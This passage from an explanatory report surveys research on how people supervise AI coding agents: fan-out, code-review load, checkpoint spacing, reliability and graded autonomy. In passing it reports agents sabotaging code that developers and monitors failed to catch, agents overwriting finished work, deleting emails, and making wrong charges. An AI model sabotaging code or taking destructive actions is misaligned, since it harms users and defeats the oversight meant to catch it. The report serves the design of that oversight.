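Experienced users run a few more. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly use agents in parallel, and the most common number of simultaneous sessions was three. The developers usually started another agent to fill the time while the first worked. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", as the formula predicts for a person at full fan-out.

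Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each agent and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, nearly all of whom had little experience with parallel agents. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool and another 20 minutes to complete six tasks in a different project without it. They could run several agents with or without the tool.

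| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The tool helped people notice which agent needed their attention, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

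The 63% rise in tasks per minute measures the benefit of the tool, not of running more agents. No one had to work with a single agent, so the experiment can't show whether three agents are better than one, or at what point adding more stops helping. Some of the gain may come from a short training video that participants watched only before using the tool.

A more serious limitation is that nobody had to review or merge any code, and that work can take up much of the interaction time in real projects. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that people read 20 to 40. At those speeds, reading one minute's output takes 3.5 to 10 minutes, and the formula gives a fan-out of 1.1 to 1.3. Agents don't write code continuously, so the real fan-out is higher, but someone who keeps several agents busy is probably not reading everything they write. Long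 and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### When output doubles and review doesn't

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests (proposed code changes). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

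The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the study's main estimate, AI use multiplied output by 1.46, and company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase. That estimate is less certain than the raw increase because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

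Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

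The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team reverses a change only after someone finds a problem with it, and people were examining less of the code. The measure also misses defects that developers repair in other ways, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such problems. They didn't record how many agents each developer ran, so their results don't show how many agents one person can supervise either.

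Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects: output grew while human review comments per line of code fell. They propose that developers regularly explain their work to an independent auditor without help from AI, and stop developing any part they can't explain. These audits would test whether anyone understands the code, which an approval without comment doesn't show.

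### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Supervising agents may also tire people out. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by Boston Consulting Group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Work that required close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used four or more AI tools reported lower productivity than those who used up to three.

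The survey is weak evidence about cause because all its data is self-reported. Jobs that need close oversight may also be more demanding in other ways, and people who are exhausted for some other reason may answer every question about work more negatively. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced this kind of fatigue at some point. That could include people who felt it only once, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused it.

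The differences between jobs aren't clear evidence that agents are the cause either. In ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, 26% of people in marketing reported such fatigue, compared with 18% in software development, although people have adopted agents most widely for coding.

Experiments so far add little. ParallelPilot's users said that keeping track of agents took less effort with the tool, but they used it for only 20 minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded heart and breathing measures, which didn't reliably differ between tasks with and without defects. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) describes the mental demands of supervising AI in medicine as understudied. A better test would assign people different numbers of agents for whole working days, count the errors they miss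 and ask how tired they are.

### Longer runs and larger reviews

Letting each agent work longer before someone reviews the result does not necessarily raise fan-out. A longer run usually produces more to review, so interaction time rises along with neglect time.

Suppose a person needs three minutes to get back into any task, plus one minute for every ten minutes the agent worked. A 20-minute run then takes five minutes to review, as before. The last column shows what happens if the person spends only five minutes on every run, however long.

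| Time the agent works alone | Full review | Fan-out with a full review | Fan-out with a five-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 9 minutes | 7.7 | 13 |
| 4 hours | 27 minutes | 9.9 | 49 |

With full reviews, making runs twelve times as long only doubles the fan-out, and no run length can raise it above 11. The gain comes entirely from getting back into a task less often. If large changes take more time per line to understand, the gain would be smaller, and fan-out could even fall. One person can supervise 49 agents only by skimping on review, giving a little over a minute to each hour of an agent's work.

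Longer runs also delay the discovery of mistakes. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first mistake typically came 18% of the way through. If the same were true of a four-hour run, the agent would work for more than three hours after its first mistake before anyone looked at the result.

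## How much autonomy the measurements support

A user who plans to leave an agent alone for a thousand steps has to decide how often to have its work checked. The answer depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how many of them a check catches, and whether the agent can undo them.

### The longest unattended run

If a single error ruins the result, a user who needs a success rate of at least $R$ from an agent with per-step accuracy $r$ can allow at most

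$$H = \frac{\ln R}{\ln r}$$

steps without a check.

| Per-step accuracy | Longest run for 80% success | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 steps | 5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 223 steps | 51 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 steps | 512 | 100 |

$r$ should include only the errors that the agent fails to repair, and it has to be estimated from the user's own kind of work. METR's time horizons can't be used for this, because estimates of success rates far above 50% depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data.

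In practice, most runs are short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. An agent needs a per-step accuracy of 99.5% to have a 95% chance that all ten actions succeed, and 99.95% for 100 actions. The real requirement is lower because many actions, such as reading a file or running a test, can fail harmlessly.

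### Checks along the way

An agent with 99.9% per-step accuracy completes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time if nothing checks its work. If a perfect check follows every 50 steps and the agent redoes any segment that fails, it always gets the right result eventually. Each attempt at a segment is free of errors with probability $0.999^{50}$, or 95.1%, so a segment takes 1.05 attempts on average. The whole task therefore takes about 5% more work, plus about 21 checks.

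Real checks miss things. If each check catches 80% of the bad segments and never rejects a good one, 1.0% of the accepted segments are bad, and all 20 are good 81.5% of the time. Checking more often barely helps:

| Steps between checks | Extra work with perfect checks | Final success if checks catch 80% of bad segments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 5% | 81.5% |
| 250 | 28% | 80.2% |
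| 1,000 (only at the end) | 172% | 74.4% |

Frequent checks reduce rework, but about a fifth of the errors get through however far apart the checks are. Short segments may be easier to check, which would somewhat strengthen the case for frequent checks. To finish the task correctly 95% of the time, the user needs checks that catch 95% of the bad segments. If the checks caught only 39%, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden defects, the task would be finished correctly 54% of the time.

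A second check can help if it misses different errors. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives how several independent checks on the same work combine. In this example, two checks that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, and final success would also rise to 96%. But independence is hard to achieve. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between an agent's attempts can conceal errors. Giving the checking model its own workspace, tools for gathering evidence and written checking procedures worked better. With Gemini 3.5 Flash both doing and checking the work, this raised scores over a single attempt by 6.7 points on one benchmark and 8.9 on another.

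The calculation also assumes that a new attempt at a failed segment has the same 95.1% chance of success as the first. In METR's data, though, repeated attempts at the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. An agent may therefore redo a hard segment many times without success, so the harness should pass it to a person after a few failed attempts.

### How far apart to put the checks

The best spacing depends on the cost of a check. If a perfect check costs as much as $c$ steps and the error rate per step is $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues give the expected cost of an $n$-step task with a check every $k$ steps as

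$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k + c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}.$$

The task has $n/k$ segments. Each attempt at a segment takes $k + c$ units of work, and each segment needs $(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$ attempts on average. The expected total work is lowest when the segment length $k$ is roughly $\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$.

| Error rate per step | Longest unchecked run for 95% success | Cheapest spacing if a check costs ten steps |
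|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 steps | 95 steps |
| 0.4% | 12 steps | 45 steps |
| 1% | 5 steps | 27 steps |

The spacing between checks can be longer than the unchecked run because the agent can redo a segment that fails its check. Quadrupling the error rate cuts the unchecked run to about a quarter of its length, but cuts the most efficient spacing only to about half.

If accuracy falls during a run, the checks should get closer together. Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 0.5% at the thousandth. Without checks, the agent would finish 5% of the time. With a perfect check every 50 steps, repeating failed segments would add about 16% more work, and the last segment would fail 22% of the time. If a check takes as much work as ten steps, the spacing that minimizes total work shrinks from 95 steps at the start to 40 at the end. Starting each segment with a fresh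 context might prevent the decline, but the agent could lose rules that its summary leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. The model made an error on about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains. With a check every four steps, it failed on one chain in 100 and used as much compute as they had predicted. In a separate test, they counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The spacings that used the least compute were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted.

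These tasks suit the formula unusually well because a program could combine four calculations into one, so checking four steps took no more effort than checking one. A person reviewing code, however, needs longer for a larger change. Zhao and colleagues show that if the effort of a check is proportional to the length of the segment, checking after every step takes the least total effort. Checking less often saves only the fixed part of the effort, such as the time a reviewer needs to get back into the task.

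No single interval between a monitor's messages suits every run. In *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 monitored a coding agent built on GPT-5-mini and gave it advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor, the success rate was 23.9% with advice every 3 steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. On 145 tasks that it had previously solved, the success rate stayed above 88% at every interval, and runs with advice every 15 steps used a third fewer tokens than runs with advice every 3.

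A user doesn't know in advance which group a task belongs to, so Wang and colleagues built a monitor that adjusts how often it checks the agent's work. It waits longer after each check that finds nothing serious and returns to the shortest interval when it rejects a step. Across 300 tasks, one agent solved 76 more with this monitor than without one, and another solved 47 more. Some of that gain must come from the monitor's advice rather than its timing.

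Agents rarely check their own work without prompting. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), seven models ran a recognisable check after only 7% to 17% of their edits on Terminal-Bench. When the harness reminded them after an edit, they ran one within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. The harness should also keep every version that passes a check, since an agent can spoil finished work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) scores three-hour runs every 30 minutes, partly to detect agents that overwrite correct work.

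### Three separate decisions

"Autonomy" can mean how long an agent works alone, how many tasks it handles at once, or which actions it may take without asking. Each is a separate decision that needs different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that bears on it | If the agent can undo its work | If it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Per-step accuracy, and the share of errors that checks catch | Return to the last good version and redo the segment | Check before the irreversible step, however short the run |
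| Number of tasks at once | Scores on the same tasks alone and together, and the time available for review | Give each task its own copy of the files | Leave time to review each such action separately |
| Permitted actions | How often the worst mistakes happen and what they cost | Allow the action and keep a log | Require approval, or block it |

An agent that handles one kind of load well may handle another badly. GLM-5.3 matched Kimi-K3 on single tasks but not with ten at once, and it did about as well with a fixed limit of two tasks as with its own scheduling. Even if an agent can handle ten tasks, its user may be able to supervise only three, a limit known as fan-out. The length of a run is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. An agent that works all night on a copy of some files can at worst waste that time, whereas Summer Yue's agent could delete emails within minutes.

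*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action and how difficult or expensive it is to undo, not on who approved it. A person's approval makes a mistaken payment less likely but doesn't make the money easier to recover.

Reviewing an agent's action is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's actions are wrong, that a review costs $1, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Review is then worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $1 / (0.001 × 0.8), or $1,250. On these numbers, review makes sense for large payments but not for calendar entries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends weighing expected harm against review cost, and setting a separate level of autonomy for each class of task. This is difficult for the most harmful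 actions because their error rate is usually unknown.

### Whether reliability keeps pace with capability

Better models might make such limits unnecessary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The Princeton researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

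Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on customer service and almost none on GAIA. The newer agents' stated confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that is poor at this can't be relied on to ask for help at the right moment.

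The reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy. For a task with success rate $p$, the score for consistent results is $(2p-1)^2$, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Two of the three robustness measures were also already near their maximum for most models, leaving little room for improvement. The finding is therefore consistent with agents failing less often than they did in 2024, but it does mean that one success is still weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

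Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare, serious failures. Their safety score is one minus the violation rate times the average severity. This score can also hide such failures, because an agent that commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits four of the lowest severity. Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations. A language model judged the violations, and the evaluation used 26 customer-service tasks, far too few to measure rare failures.

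### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. In January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, compared with 25 minutes the previous autumn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives a median of one minute, with one turn in a thousand lasting more than 94 minutes. The two reports cover different groups of users, so the differences between their figures don't show a trend.

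Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns with experience. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who approve every action have less reason to interrupt.

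On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Nobody checked whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Interventions by its own staff also fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The comparison with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model runs. The horizon is also set at 50% success, so a user who needs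 95% has good reason to stop the agent sooner.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 55% of 100-action runs would contain at least one. The actual share of runs is likely to be lower because these actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, but the share of actions is still a poor measure of how many runs carry this risk.

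### Proposals for graded delegation

Several proposals would give agents more authority as they prove reliable. The most detailed is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind. They rate tasks partly by how easily someone can verify the result and undo the effects. For example, someone can undo drafting an email but not sending it.

Under one proposal, agents would have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would have access only during the task, with human approval where appropriate. A new agent might have a spending cap and mandatory oversight, while one with a good record would work with little intervention but lose its access if its record suddenly worsened. An agent that delegates part of its work could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If a result were too hard to verify, the system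 would keep splitting the task until each part could be checked reliably.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn against asking for approval too often, because people stop reading the requests. Their proposal would skip most of the procedure for simple, low-stakes tasks, where the overhead could outweigh the value of the task.

The proposal reports no experiments, and parts of it look doubtful. An agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, as the proposal acknowledges. Even an honest record is weak evidence about rare failures. After 300 runs without a serious failure, the true rate could still be 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a new model may make the old record irrelevant. Splitting a task until every part is easy to check also adds handoffs, and parts that pass their checks may still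 not fit together.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, and matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of permitted autonomy. At the middle level, agents' actions need human approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard. At the next level, agents may take even irreversible actions without supervision, within limits people set beforehand. Moving to that level requires much more evidence than the earlier steps, because if the limits wrongly allow an irreversible action, nobody can undo it.

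### Fixed limits and rare failures

Fixed limits go out of date quickly. If per-step accuracy improves from 99.9% to 99.98%, the longest run with 95% success grows from 51 steps to 256, and a user who keeps the old limit runs five times as many checks as necessary. METR estimates that the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about five times that of GPT-5, released six months earlier. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because this slows people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but research on complacent supervisors supports its argument.

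On the other hand, a high average can hide a failure that outweighs the benefits. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs, succeeds at 99% of them and saves $20 each time, for a total of $198,000. If one job in 10,000 destroys a database worth $1 million, the expected loss is about five times the savings. A test of 500 jobs would miss this failure 95% of the time. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would add only $1,800 to the savings and might not reduce the risk to the database.

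The first argument is strongest for the length of runs and the number of tasks, where an organisation can measure an agent's performance again whenever the model changes. The second is strongest for irreversible actions, where a better average is not a good reason to remove a safeguard. It is often easier to make the action reversible, for instance with a backup, a delay before emails go out or a folder that keeps deleted files for a month.

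### What an organisation should measure

An organisation can start with a sample of its own past tasks and have the agent do each one several times, first on its own and then under the agent's usual load. It should measure each kind of work separately, because an average over software and document tasks may not reflect performance on either. It should also reword some of the instructions, since Rabanser and colleagues found that models differ widely in how well they perform when instructions are reworded.

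To set the length of runs, an operator needs to know at which step the first unrepaired error occurs. This takes a lot of data, since even an error-free test needs about 3,000 steps to show with 95% confidence that per-step accuracy is at least 99.9%. Those steps should come from many separate runs, because errors within a run tend to cluster.

The organisation can estimate the share of errors its checks catch by planting known errors in finished work and counting how many the reviewers or tests find. It should also record how long a review takes and how often a second attempt succeeds after a first one fails. It needs these numbers to work out a sensible spacing between checks.

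Serious mistakes need a separate log that includes successful runs, because an agent can delete something valuable and still complete its task. Princeton's *Key Findings* recommends minimum standards for consistency and safety before deployment and repeated tests afterwards to detect gradual decline.

Automatic warning signs need testing before anyone relies on them. Khanal and colleagues propose one that detects a "meltdown", their term for a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses over five steps. The strongest models triggered it most often, in up to 19% of runs, and Khanal and colleagues attribute this to more ambitious strategies. A harness that stopped every flagged run might therefore interrupt some of the best work. An organisation can check this by letting a sample of flagged runs continue and comparing their success rate with that of similar unflagged runs.
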